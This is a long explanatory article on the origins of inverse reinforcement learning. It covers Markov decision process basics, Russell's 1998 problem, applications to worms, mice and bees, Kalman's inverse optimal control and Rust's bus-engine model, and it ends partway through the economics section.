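# The Origins of Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Russell's 1998 Problem and the Ng–Russell Algorithms of 2000

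## How do rewards determine behaviour in reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out, from an agent's behaviour, which reward function the agent is maximising. The agent may be an animal, a person or a machine. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each situation and action. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They gave two reasons to want such algorithms: a machine might acquire a skill by watching an expert, and a scientist might find out what a natural system is optimising.

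In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the rewards, and a program works out, typically by trial and error, how to collect as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the rewards from behaviour, but nearly all of its mathematics comes from ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The rational agent of the 1990s

Predicting behaviour from rewards and inferring rewards from behaviour both assume that an agent maximises something. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave economists a precise version of this assumption, based on axioms. In their framework, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how much it values each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability. AI used a looser version. According to Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*,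 the field early on defined intelligence as rationality, so a machine was intelligent if its actions were likely to achieve its objectives.

The objectives were narrow, though. Russell (2017) recalled in *Defining Intelligence* that AI researchers had worked with logical goals, such as reaching a place or constructing a building, and had looked for plans guaranteed to achieve them. In the real world, no plan is guaranteed to work, and goals involve trade-offs. For example, the goal of reaching a place leaves out that getting there is not worth dying for. Expected utility handles both problems by assigning a number to every outcome and weighting it by the outcome's probability.

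Russell thought the AI textbooks of the time treated subjects such as search, game playing and language separately, with nothing to connect them. The textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, published in late 1994, treated them as special cases of a rational agent choosing under different assumptions about its environment. It also included utility theory from economics and Markov decision processes from operations research. Russell remembers that most AI researchers did not know about Markov decision processes then. He was looking back after two decades and may flatter his book a little, but his account is consistent with a 1996 survey. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore wrote that interest in the subject had grown rapidly among AI researchers over the previous five to ten years.

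Russell was one of the main advocates of the perfect maximiser, but he already regarded it as an idealisation. He argued that exact maximisation is computationally infeasible even in chess, let alone in the world, and preferred to define intelligence by the best program that a given finite machine can run. This matters when inferring an agent's goals from its actions, because a mistake can look exactly like an odd preference.

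### A bee, two patches and a discount factor

A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice with five parts. A bee foraging between two patches of flowers can illustrate all five.

- **States** are the situations the agent can be in. The bee is either at patch A or at patch B.
- **Actions** are what the agent can do. The bee can stay or switch.
- **Transition probabilities**, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The bee's moves always succeed, so each of these is 0 or 1.
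- **The reward function**, R, gives 0 at A and 1 at B.
- **The discount factor**, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. For the bee it is 0.9.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The bee in this example is very simple because its flowers never run out of nectar and flying doesn't reduce its reward.

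A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.9 a unit of nectar is worth 1 now, 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. Kaelbling and colleagues interpreted γ as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) explains that, under the survival interpretation, the interaction has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step, and the agent expects to last for about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.9, our bee looks roughly ten steps ahead.

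A policy, π, assigns an action to each state. With two patches and two actions, the bee has four possible policies. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent starts there and follows the policy, including the reward of the starting state.

| Policy | Value at A | Value at B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B and remain there | 9 | 10 |
| Stay wherever it is | 0 | 10 |
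| Always switch | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| Go to A and remain there | 0 | 1 |

The policy in the first row is the best the bee can do from either patch. Checking it against every other policy is practical when there are only four, but the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so twenty states with two actions give over a million. Equations named after the mathematician Richard Bellman make it possible to compute values without adding up infinite sums and to recognise the best policy without listing the others.

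### The value of a fixed policy

The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. For a fixed policy π this gives one equation per state:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Under "go to B and remain there", the equation at B is V(B) = 1 + 0.9 V(B). Subtracting 0.9 V(B) from both sides leaves 0.1 V(B) = 1, so V(B) = 10. From A the bee collects nothing now and is at B one step later, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

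With many states it is easier to write all the equations at once. Stack the values into a column V and the rewards into a column R, in the same order of states. Let P be the square table of transition probabilities under the policy: the row is the state the agent is in, the column is the state it goes to, and each row adds up to 1. The equations become V = R + γPV. Collecting the V terms gives (I − γP)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which leaves any column unchanged. Hence

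V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

The superscript −1 marks the inverse matrix, which undoes multiplication by I − γP. This inverse always exists because I − γP cannot turn a non-zero column x into zeros. If it did, x would equal γPx. But every entry of Px is a weighted average of the entries of x, so no entry of γPx can exceed, in absolute value, γ times the largest absolute value in x. Since γ is less than 1, x can equal γPx only if x is zero.

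For the bee that goes to B and remains there, with A listed first, the matrices are:

```
P = | 0  1 |     I − γP = | 1  −0.9 |     (I − γP)⁻¹ = | 1   9 |
    | 0  1 |              | 0   0.1 |                  | 0  10 |
```

Multiplying the last matrix by the rewards (0, 1) gives (9, 10) again. *Linking PageRank, Time Reversal, and Policy Evaluation* (Avrachenkov, Gregoris and Litvak, 2026) expands the inverse as the infinite sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, in which the term with power t describes where the agent will be t steps from now. Each entry of the matrix is thus a count of visits to a state, with later visits counting for less. If the bee starts at A, it is there once, now, and its future visits to B add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 9. Reinforcement learning researchers call this table of discounted visits the successor representation, and *SR-Reward* (2025) defines it this way.

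So under a fixed policy, value is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights depend only on the policy, the transition probabilities and γ. Because we can calculate the weights without knowing the rewards, the formula is useful in reverse, when R is the unknown.

### When is a policy optimal?

An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Finding one requires a second quantity, the action value Q(s, a), which is the value the agent can expect if it takes action a once in state s and then follows the policy.

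Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Under the policy "go to B and remain there", switching at A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while staying one step longer before going is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. At B, staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while leaving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 because the bee would then have to come back. In either patch, a single wrong move reduces the value by 0.9.

That is already a proof that the policy is optimal, although the check covered only single departures from it and not whole alternative policies. The reason lies in the Bellman equation for optimal values, written V∗:

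V∗(s) = R(s) + γ max Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′)

where "max" picks the action a that makes the sum largest. Only one set of values solves this equation. If no single change of action improves on a policy, the policy's own values solve it, so they must be the optimal values. Several policies may share those values, but Kaelbling and colleagues cite a result of Bellman's from 1957 that at least one optimal policy is deterministic and never changes over time. The agent gains nothing by tossing coins or by keeping a diary.

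Policy iteration repeats this check until no change improves the policy. If the bee starts with the policy "stay wherever it is", the values are 0 at A and 10 at B. Switching at A would raise the value there from 0 to 9, so the algorithm changes that action. The new policy, "go to B and remain there", cannot be improved, so the algorithm stops. Value iteration skips policies and repeatedly applies the optimal equation to a guess of the values. From a guess of 0 everywhere, the bee's values at A and B become (0, 1), then (0.9, 1.9), then (1.71, 2.71), and the largest error shrinks by a tenth each round. The values take many rounds to approach 9 and 10, but the behaviour is right after one round because B already has a higher value than A. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that this often happens in practice.

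The best behaviour depends on the discount factor γ as well as the rewards. In an example from the same survey, an agent makes a single choice among three routes. With γ = 0.9, the routes are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. With γ = 0.2 and the same rewards, the first is best. In the bee example, if γ is 0, only the present patch counts, and no action can alter it. All four policies are then equally good, so the bee's flights would carry no information about what it likes.

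Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the "reward hypothesis" that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Murphy answers that this depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Some limits on what rewards can express come only from how the modeller defines states and rewards. Suppose a bee prefers whichever patch it did not visit last. Fixed rewards for patches A and B cannot capture that preference, so the modeller has to reward switching or include the previous patch in the state. Someone inferring rewards from behaviour has to make that choice before knowing what the bee likes.

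### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to find an optimal policy, given a Markov decision process that includes its reward function. The inverse problem is to find a reward function under which an agent's behaviour is optimal, given that behaviour and the rest of the process.

Solving the inverse problem often means solving the forward problem many times. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual method in both economics and machine learning, which is to propose a reward, compute the behaviour it implies, compare that with the recorded behaviour, and adjust the reward. The economists' version contains the same matrix formula, with β for the discount factor and E for the transition matrix.

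An observer who could see the bee's values could calculate its rewards without searching. The equation (I − γP)V = R gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 at A and 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 at B. But the observer sees only the bee leave A, settle at B and stay there. If the bee maximises value, this behaviour shows only that no other choice would have been worth more.

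## What did Russell ask in 1998, and why did he look at foraging animals?

In July 1998, Russell published a three-page extended abstract, *Learning agents for uncertain environments*, at COLT, the annual Conference on Computational Learning Theory. In it he posed inverse reinforcement learning as an open problem. Someone observing an agent has up to three kinds of information:

- measurements of what the agent does over time, in varied circumstances
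- measurements of what reaches the agent's senses, if the problem calls for them
- a model of the physical world, including the agent's own body, if one is available

From these, the observer has to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

Most later researchers worked on the simpler inverse problem described above, in which only the reward function is unknown. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume that the observer sees the agent's states and actions perfectly. Someone watching an animal in a field starts with much less information, and can make mistakes if any item on Russell's list is missing.

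### Why the observer needs each kind of information

In the earlier example, the bee leaves patch A, where the reward is 0, for patch B, where the nectar is worth 1. Suppose a spider at B now lowers the reward there by an unknown amount w. If the bee still goes to B, the observer learns only that w can't be more than 1, however many times the bee repeats the trip. w could even be negative, which would mean the bee likes spiders.

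The observer can narrow down how the bee trades nectar against danger by varying the number of spiders, rather than by watching for longer. If the bee still goes to B when there are two spiders, w is at most 1/2. If it stays at A when there are three, w is at least 1/3. These limits assume that each spider lowers the reward by the same amount, which is itself a guess about the bee's preferences.

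The observer also has to know what the bee can sense. A bee that lands next to a spider may not care about spiders, or it may not have noticed this one. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) later presented a method for inferring both the preferences and the internal world model of an agent that senses only part of its surroundings. The paper tests the method on simulated agents doing a task that neuroscientists use, catching fireflies in virtual reality.

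The observer uses the model of the environment to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In a Markov decision process, the transition probabilities provide this information. Russell's version of the model includes the agent's body, because a bee that never flies into a strong headwind may be unable to, and an observer who thinks it could will conclude that it dislikes wind.

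### A model bee that learns about flowers

When Russell posed his problem, neuroscientists were already using reinforcement learning to explain animal behaviour. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski built one such model in *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning* to explain an experiment by Real and colleagues, who let bumblebees forage on artificial blue and yellow flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of nectar. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest were empty, so both colours had the same average. The bees made 85% of their visits to blue flowers. When the experimenters reversed the colours, the bees changed their preference within one to three visits.

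The model bee stores one number per colour, which is its prediction of the reward from a flower of that colour. After each visit it updates the number for the colour it has just tried:

new prediction = old prediction + λ × (reward received − old prediction)

The constant λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and controls how fast the bee forgets. With λ = 0.9, the latest flower accounts for nine tenths of the prediction. The bee then chooses its next flower at random, but with odds that favour the higher prediction. If B and Y are the predictions for blue and yellow, the probability of choosing yellow is

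e^(μY) / (e^(μB) + e^(μY))

where a larger μ (mu) makes the bee stick more closely to the better colour.

The bracketed term in the update rule is a prediction error, the difference between what the bee got and what it expected. Montague and colleagues proposed that a single neuron with widespread connections in the brain could broadcast this error, both to correct the predictions and to steer the bee's flight. They were thinking of VUMmx1, a honeybee neuron that becomes active when the bee tastes sugar. Its activity can replace the sugar when experimenters train a bee to respond to an odour.

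With λ = 0.9, the model fit the data well, making 83% of its visits to blue, against 85% for the real bees. After the reversal, the figures were 20% and 23%. In another version of the experiment, the researchers raised the average amount of nectar in the variable flowers until the bees visited both colours equally often. The model also reproduced this trade-off between average and variability, again better with λ = 0.9 than with λ = 0.1.

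To run the model, though, Montague and colleagues had to decide how rewarding a given amount of nectar is. They assumed a saturating curve, on which each extra drop adds less reward than the one before. Harder and Real had earlier suggested a curve of this kind on biomechanical grounds. But the curve was still an input to the model, which produced the bees' choices as its output.

The bee's choices alone reveal little about the shape of its reward curve, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 2 microlitres of nectar give a reward of 0.5 and 6 microlitres give 0.9, values invented to represent a saturating curve, and that λ is 0.9 and μ is 5. After an empty yellow flower, the predicted reward for yellow falls close to zero, and the bee picks yellow only about one time in ten. In the long run, about 88% of its visits are to blue. If the reward is instead proportional to the nectar, at 0.3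 and 0.9, yellow is on average as good as blue. The model bee still makes about 73% of its visits to blue, because one empty flower erases nearly everything it had learned about yellow. Its preference for blue therefore comes partly from the reward curve and partly from how quickly it forgets, so an observer who attributed all of it to the reward would infer the wrong curve.

Choosing between the blue and yellow flowers is a two-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice between two options with uncertain payoffs. Researchers often fit numbers like λ and μ to an animal's recorded choices in such tasks. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) treats this fitting as a special case of inverse reinforcement learning in which the agent's choices don't affect the situation it faces next.

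### Why not just assume the reward?

Montague and colleagues assumed that bees want nectar, and asked whether a simple learning rule in a plausible brain could then produce the observed behaviour. This is a reasonable way to test a learning rule but a poor way to find out about the reward, because a convenient choice of λ or μ can hide a wrong assumption about the reward.

A biologist who assumes a reward function has a harder time defending it when the animal cares about several things at once. A bee, for example, may weigh nectar against flight time, wind and predators. The biologist can list these factors without knowing how much each one matters, and the bee's behaviour depends on their relative weights. If biologists cannot work out the weights beforehand, they have to estimate them from observation, which makes the reward function an unknown to be measured.

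Biologists can make a reasonable estimate of some of the weights beforehand by converting everything into energy. The bee model in *The importance of exploration* (2025) uses the net rate of energy gain from a foraging site, which depends on the energy in a load of nectar, the energy the bee spends on flying and harvesting, and the time both take. In one of the model's two sets of parameter values, a flower holds 0.8 microlitres of nectar at 3.99 joules per microlitre, or about 3.2 joules, and takes the bee five seconds. In the other, a flower yields about 7 joules and takes 7.67 seconds. The model accounts for distance through the bee's flight speed and the energy it burns per second in the air. This gives an exchange rate between nectar, distance and time that nobody had to infer from the bee's choices, but it doesn't show that bees actually use that rate.

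Danger is harder to quantify because the threat from a spider can't be measured in joules. *Spatio-temporal dynamics of bumblebees foraging under predation risk* (Lenz, Ings and Chittka, 2011) analysed an experiment in which bumblebees foraged first without spiders, then among artificial ones, and again a day later as a memory test. According to *Search for Food of Birds, Fish and Insects* (2018), 30 bees flew one at a time in a cubic arena while two high-speed cameras tracked them, and the flowers refilled after each drink.

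The bees changed how they flew when there was a risk of predators. The important change was in how a bee's velocity at one moment related to its velocity a little later, rather than in the distribution of speeds. Lenz and colleagues reproduced this change with an equation in which the predator repels the bee. This is good evidence that bumblebees care about more than nectar. But the equation describes a flight path, and we can't work out from it how much nectar a bee would give up to avoid a spider, which we would need to know to write a reward function.

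Guessing the weights and adjusting them until the simulated animals look right is not easy either. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020) notes that costs that produce the desired long-term behaviour are hard to define, and infers them from recorded movements instead.

### What dates from 1998 and what from 2000

Russell's 1998 abstract and the 2000 paper make overlapping arguments. Arora and Doshi credit the abstract with the idea that inverse reinforcement learning could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. They also credit it with the argument that a reward function transfers better than a policy. If the environment becomes a little noisier, an animal's old policy may no longer work, but the animal still wants the same things. The point that an observer may know which factors an agent balances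 but not how it weights them also goes back to 1998, at least in its general form. So does the hope of teaching machines from demonstrations.

The evidence for particular animals comes from the 2000 paper, whose introduction uses bee foraging and birdsong as examples. In that introduction, as Rawat and Rust quote them, Ng and Russell gave the use of reinforcement learning for "potential models for human and animal learning" as one motive, and argued that a reward function often describes behaviour much more parsimoniously than a policy does. The published accounts of the 1998 abstract show only that Russell was thinking about animals and about people, whose preferences economists had long been inferring from their choices, though he may well have had bees in mind.

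### Worms on a temperature gradient

Biologists were slow to take up the question. The early successes of inverse reinforcement learning were in engineering, especially in flying model helicopters, and the first studies of natural behaviour were mostly about people. Twenty years after Russell's abstract, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* that they believed theirs was the first study to use the method on a freely behaving animal. Yamaguchi explained the project to Neuroscience News in *What Do Animals Want?* with an objection similar to Russell's, that existing models start from known rewards, so researchers can't use them when an animal is free to do as it likes.

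The animal was *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Worms that have grown up with food at a certain temperature later move towards that temperature, while worms that have starved at it move away. Biologists already knew this, but not how a worm finds its way without a map of the plate or the ability to see which end is warm.

The researchers raised worms at 20°C, put 80 to 150 at a time on plates with a temperature gradient, and tracked them for an hour. The gradients ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C. Russell's requirement about sensory inputs affects the choice of states here, because a worm can't sense its position on the plate, which would be the obvious state to use for a robot. Earlier experiments had shown that a type of neuron called AFD responds to changes in temperature, so Yamaguchi and colleagues defined a worm's state by the current temperature and how fast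 it was rising or falling.

They also needed a model of the body. A crawling worm tends to keep going the way it is already going, and turning costs effort. The model therefore starts from where the worm would drift without any steering, and assumes that

probability of moving to a state ∝ probability of drifting there × e^(value of that state)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the worm could drift into either of two states with equal probability but moves into one of them three times as often. The value of that state must then be higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The researchers searched for the values that made the recorded movements most likely, with a penalty for values that jumped between neighbouring states. On artificial data, where they knew the right answer, the penalty cut the error by 88%. The rewards then followed from the values through a version of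 the Bellman equation.

For the fed worms, the most desirable state was a steady 20°C, as expected. Below 20°C they favoured states in which the temperature was rising, and above it states in which it was falling. They also had a separate tendency to travel along lines of constant temperature. Starved worms kept that tendency, but they avoided 20°C and ignored whether the temperature was changing, using only its current value. Worms whose AFD neurons the researchers had destroyed moved toward colder temperatures and also ignored changes in temperature.

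Yamaguchi and colleagues checked these results more carefully than many later studies did. A model with both numbers predicted the fed worms' movements better than one with temperature alone (p = 0.0002). They also shuffled the temperature records into 1,000 artificial datasets, and neither strategy appeared in them by chance (p < 0.001 for each). But the method didn't capture the worms' sharp turns, which are rare compared with their long, gently curving runs. Most of the findings concern the worms' strategy. The researchers also calculated a reward function, but they based their interpretation on the values, which combine the reward with the cost of steering.

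### Mice that change their minds

An animal's rewards may soon change, for example when it eats and is no longer hungry. Inverse reinforcement learning methods usually assume a single unchanging reward function. In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow suggested in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* that this mismatch was one reason neuroscientists had made so little use of these methods.

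Their data came from an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, who had let two groups of ten mice explore a labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. The labyrinth had 127 nodes, and at each one a mouse could stay, go left, go right or turn back. One group was thirsty and could drink at a port at the end of one branch, while the other group was not thirsty and had no port. Each mouse made over a hundred trips from its home.

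Ashwood and colleagues described the reward with a few "goal maps". Each map gives every node in the labyrinth a number, and the reward at any moment is a weighted sum of the maps:

reward at node s at time t = α₁(t) u₁(s) + α₂(t) u₂(s) + …

Here u₁ and u₂ are the maps, and the α's are weights that drift slowly over time. The method fits the maps and weights to the mice's movements. Without the maps, it would need a separate reward for every node at every second.

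The researchers fitted the model to 160 trips by thirsty mice and tested it on another 40. Two maps were enough, one with a high reward at the water port and the other with a high reward at home. The water map had more weight at the start of a trip, and the home map overtook it after about six seconds. The mice that were not thirsty also had a home map, along with one the researchers called "explore", which gave a reward at many nodes and a very low one at home. In both groups, the model predicted the held-out trips much better than methods with a fixed reward.

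The water port was a useful test because everyone knew that thirsty mice want water, and the method found this without having it as an input. The explore map is harder to judge because there was nothing to check it against. The six-second figure describes one kind of trip rather than the mice's whole night, because the researchers used a clustering algorithm to pick out about 200 trips with a similar time course. Ashwood and colleagues also noted that the method needs over a hundred trips and assumes a particular formula for how an animal turns values into choices.

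The mouse's reward function may not change. A modeller could include thirst in the state, just as they could include the last patch visited for the bee that prefers to switch patches. Nobody recorded the mouse's thirst, so the drifting weights stand in for it.

### The same mice, with a different number of goals

Several groups have since tried to improve on the drifting weights. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), Ke and colleagues presented SWIRL, a method in which an animal switches between separate reward functions instead of changing gradually from one to another. Its rewards and choices can also depend on what it has recently done. By contrast, in *Learning Task-Agnostic Motifs to Capture the Continuous Nature of Animal Behavior* (2025), Wang, Ke and colleagues argued that dividing behaviour into discrete units oversimplifies it,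 and modelled it as a continuously changing mixture of basic patterns.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, kept the switching but changed how the model represents history. In the labyrinth, the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse's history clearly mattered. SWIRL includes recent locations in the state, but with 127 nodes, even two locations require 127² = 16,129 states. Sheng and colleagues instead used a small neural network to summarise everything the mouse had done so far. They first tried it on a simulated agent that becomes frustrated. Each time the agent hits a barrier, its probability of giving up on its goal rises by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. The network tracked the build-up of frustration, which a model without memory could not do.

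For the thirsty mice, the new method predicted held-out behaviour better than SWIRL did, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73 (closer to zero is better). It found three intentions, which Sheng and colleagues called water, home and explore. These were consistent with the intentions SWIRL had found.

Sheng and colleagues aren't quite right that Ashwood and colleagues had identified these modes too, because Ashwood and colleagues found the explore map in the mice that had enough water. When they gave their model a third map for the thirsty mice, it produced the water map again. So their method finds two goals for the same ten thirsty animals, while the others find three. Differences in how the data were prepared may explain this. Ashwood and colleagues selected similar trips, whereas Sheng and colleagues followed Ke and colleagues in cutting the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps,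 which would include more of the mice's wandering.

The number of goals is also partly the modeller's decision. In the 2026 study, predictions kept improving as the researchers allowed more intentions, but the gains levelled off from four. They chose three because the task had two obvious events, drinking and going home, and because SWIRL's main results also used three. That choice is sensible, but it means the conclusion that mice have three goals in this labyrinth did not come from the method alone.

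### From labyrinths back to foraging

More recently, in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied mice hunting crickets and found that the animals switched between a small set of objectives during a hunt. They also traced how the inferred rewards changed as mice learned to navigate a labyrinth with cues. In both cases the models predicted actions they had not been trained on and could generate long stretches of realistic behaviour. Jha, who also co-wrote the 2022 study, leads Stanford University's *Characterizing Goal-driven Dynamics Underlying Naturalistic Behavior*, a project funded in 2025 to model foraging in macaques and rodents.

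These studies usually judge an inferred reward by how well it predicts choices, but the model bee showed that a wrong reward can predict them fairly well if another part of the model compensates. Independent evidence about the reward would be better. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared its inferred rewards with such evidence, using data from mice that wandered around an arena without food or water. A depth camera recorded the mice, and software divided their movements into short units such as grooming and sniffing. The experimenters also measured dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in learning from rewards. Earlier work on the same animals had shown that a simulated agent with dopamine as its reward would reproduce the mice's sequences of movements. The 2025 study inferred rewards from the movements, and these rewards correlated with the dopamine recordings.

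This is the closest anyone has come to checking an inferred reward against something inside the animal. The check is indirect, because much of the evidence links dopamine to prediction errors, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. A mouse that gets exactly what it expects may have a large reward but no prediction error.

*Buzz, Choose, Forget* (2025) models bees choosing between the left and right arms of a Y-shaped maze. It estimates how far back each bee's memory reaches and predicts the bee's choices by imitating its policy, without inferring a reward. Individual bees used different strategies, which an average like Real's 85% would hide. Imitation is enough to predict which way a bee will turn in that maze, but to predict what it would do if a spider were waiting in the left arm, a researcher would still need to know how much weight the bee gives to avoiding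 spiders.

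## Had economists and control engineers already asked the question?

Thirty-four years before Russell's abstract, the control engineer Rudolf Kalman asked a narrower version of the same question in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). He called it the inverse problem of optimal control theory: given a control law, find every performance index for which that law is optimal. A control law is a policy that turns a machine's current state into a command, such as an autopilot's steering command. A performance index is a total cost that the law should minimize, so it is a reward function with the sign reversed. Economists reached the question in the 1980s, while studying how people decide when to replace equipment or renew a patent.

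### Which cost does an autopilot minimise?

Control engineers normally chose a cost function and then computed the best control law for it, but the cost function was hard to choose. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) described designers who tried one cost function after another until the resulting machine behaved well, so the real standard was the designers' own judgement. Kalman started from the control law instead, and hoped to discover what all optimal laws have in common.

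If any cost is allowed, the question is too easy, because even an unstable machine is optimal for some cost. Kalman therefore assumed that the machine and its control law are linear and don't change over time, that sensors can measure every state variable, and that there is only one control. He also assumed that costs are quadratic, meaning they grow with the squares of the error and the effort.

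A one-variable example shows how the inverse calculation works. Let x be a vehicle's distance from its course, and suppose that without steering x grows at a rate equal to x. With a steering command u, the rate of change becomes x + u. The control law is u = −kx, where a larger k means harder steering. The cost is the integral of qx² + u² over all future time, where q is the weight on error relative to steering effort.

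Suppose the lowest possible future cost from position x is px², for some number p. Under the best law, the cost paid at each moment exactly equals the fall in future cost, and no other command does better. The best u therefore makes

qx² + u² + 2px(x + u)

as small as possible, and the minimum is zero. The minimum lies at u = −px, so k equals p. Putting this back into the expression gives the answer to the inverse problem:

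q = k² − 2k

An observer who sees k = 3 can conclude that q = 3, so squared error is weighted three times as heavily as squared effort. If k = 1.5, the vehicle still returns to its course, but q is −0.75, which would reward being off course. A control law can therefore work without being optimal for any sensible cost function of this kind.

Kalman found a general test that separates the two cases. As Obermayer and Muckler summarise it, an optimal law must be stable, and a law is optimal exactly when feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components. In the example, feedback with k = 3 halves the effect of a slow change in how the vehicle responds, while k = 1.5 doubles it.

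Obermayer and Muckler wanted to apply this to people. Engineers often said that a trained pilot behaves optimally, but nobody could say by what standard. In 1960, Leonard had varied the settings of mathematical models of human operators and found that people often came close to minimising the mean squared tracking error. An exception was aileron control in a simulated F-80, where subjects steered loosely and concentrated on pitch. Obermayer and Muckler took existing models of human operators and calculated which costs those models would minimise. The results were inconclusive, partly because some models did not suit the theory. Still, in 1965 they were already trying to find out what a natural system optimises, which was one of the two reasons Ng and Russell gave for their algorithms.

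### Harold Zurcher's buses

The best-known early example from economics is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. In a footnote, Rust observed that research on replacing equipment usually started from the costs and derived the best strategy. He described his own paper as solving the "inverse" problem of inferring the objective from the decisions. Economists call this structural estimation, which means inferring preferences and beliefs from choices by fitting a model of an optimising agent. Rust knew of at least four earlier studies that had estimated models of this type.

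Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and repair records for 162 buses, running from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust fitted his model to the 104 newest, which gave him 8,156 monthly observations. In the terms of a Markov decision process, the model looks like this:

- **The state** is the bus's mileage since its last engine replacement, divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles.
- **The actions** are to keep the engine or replace it.
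- **The transition probabilities** come straight from the odometers. If Zurcher keeps the engine, the bus stays in its band with a probability of 35%, moves up one band with 64% and moves up two with 1%. Replacing the engine resets the mileage to zero.
- **The reward** is minus the month's cost. Keeping the engine costs c(x), the operating cost at mileage x. Replacing it costs RC, the price of a replacement, plus c(0).

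The operating cost includes fuel, repairs, and the goodwill Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus broke down with passengers on board. No ledger records that loss, so Rust had to infer it from Zurcher's choices. Rust set c(0) to zero because adding the same amount to every cost does not change any decision.

### Why the model needs something the observer can't see

The best policy in this model is to replace an engine once its mileage passes a fixed threshold. But Zurcher replaced one engine at 82,400 miles and another at 387,300. Shum's *Lecture notes* give the simplest form of the problem, in which two buses have the same mileage and Zurcher replaces the engine of only one. No threshold allows this, so the model gives such records a probability of zero whatever the costs are, and Rust could not compare one guess about the costs with another.

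The usual remedy was to add a random error to the predicted decision. Rust thought this inconsistent, because it describes a man who works out the best decision and then departs from it at random. He assumed instead that Zurcher knew things that the odometer doesn't show. A driver might have reported that the bus was running smoothly, or all the service bays might have been full that month. Rust represented this knowledge by adding what economists call a taste or preference shock, ε, to the reward of each action. Zurcher sees these shocks and optimises perfectly, so his decisions look random only to an observer who can't see them.

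If the shocks have a particular distribution, the probability of each action follows from a short calculation. Let Q(keep) and Q(replace) be the values of the two actions at some mileage, without this month's shocks, and let D be Q(replace) − Q(keep). Zurcher replaces the engine if D plus the shock to replacing is greater than the shock to keeping. Rust assumed that the shocks are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, in which the probability of a draw below t is exp(−e^(−t)). (He also shifted the distribution to give it a mean of zero, but the shift cancels out.)

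1. Suppose the shock to replacing is t. Zurcher replaces the engine if the shock to keeping is below t + D, which has a probability of exp(−e^(−t−D)).
2. Since t itself is random, average this over all values of t, weighting each by its density, e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)). The result is the integral of e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)(1 + e^(−D))) over all t.
3. Write z for e^(−t). The integral becomes that of exp(−z(1 + e^(−D))) from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^(−D)).

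Multiplying top and bottom by e^Q(replace) gives

P(replace) = e^Q(replace) / (e^Q(replace) + e^Q(keep))

With more actions, the denominator has one term for each. This is the softmax rule, which economists call the multinomial logit. If the shocks have a scale σ other than 1, every Q is divided by σ. The model bee in the previous section chose between blue and yellow flowers by the same formula, with μ in place of 1/σ. Here the formula follows from exact optimisation with hidden information, whereas the bee model assumed it.

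The shocks also change the value of the future. If two actions are each worth 0 before the shocks and σ is 1, the choice between them is worth about 0.69 on average, because Zurcher can take whichever has the better shock that month. In general, the expected value of a state is

V(s) = σ log Σ e^(Q(s, a)/σ)

where the sum runs over the actions. This expression replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation for optimal values.

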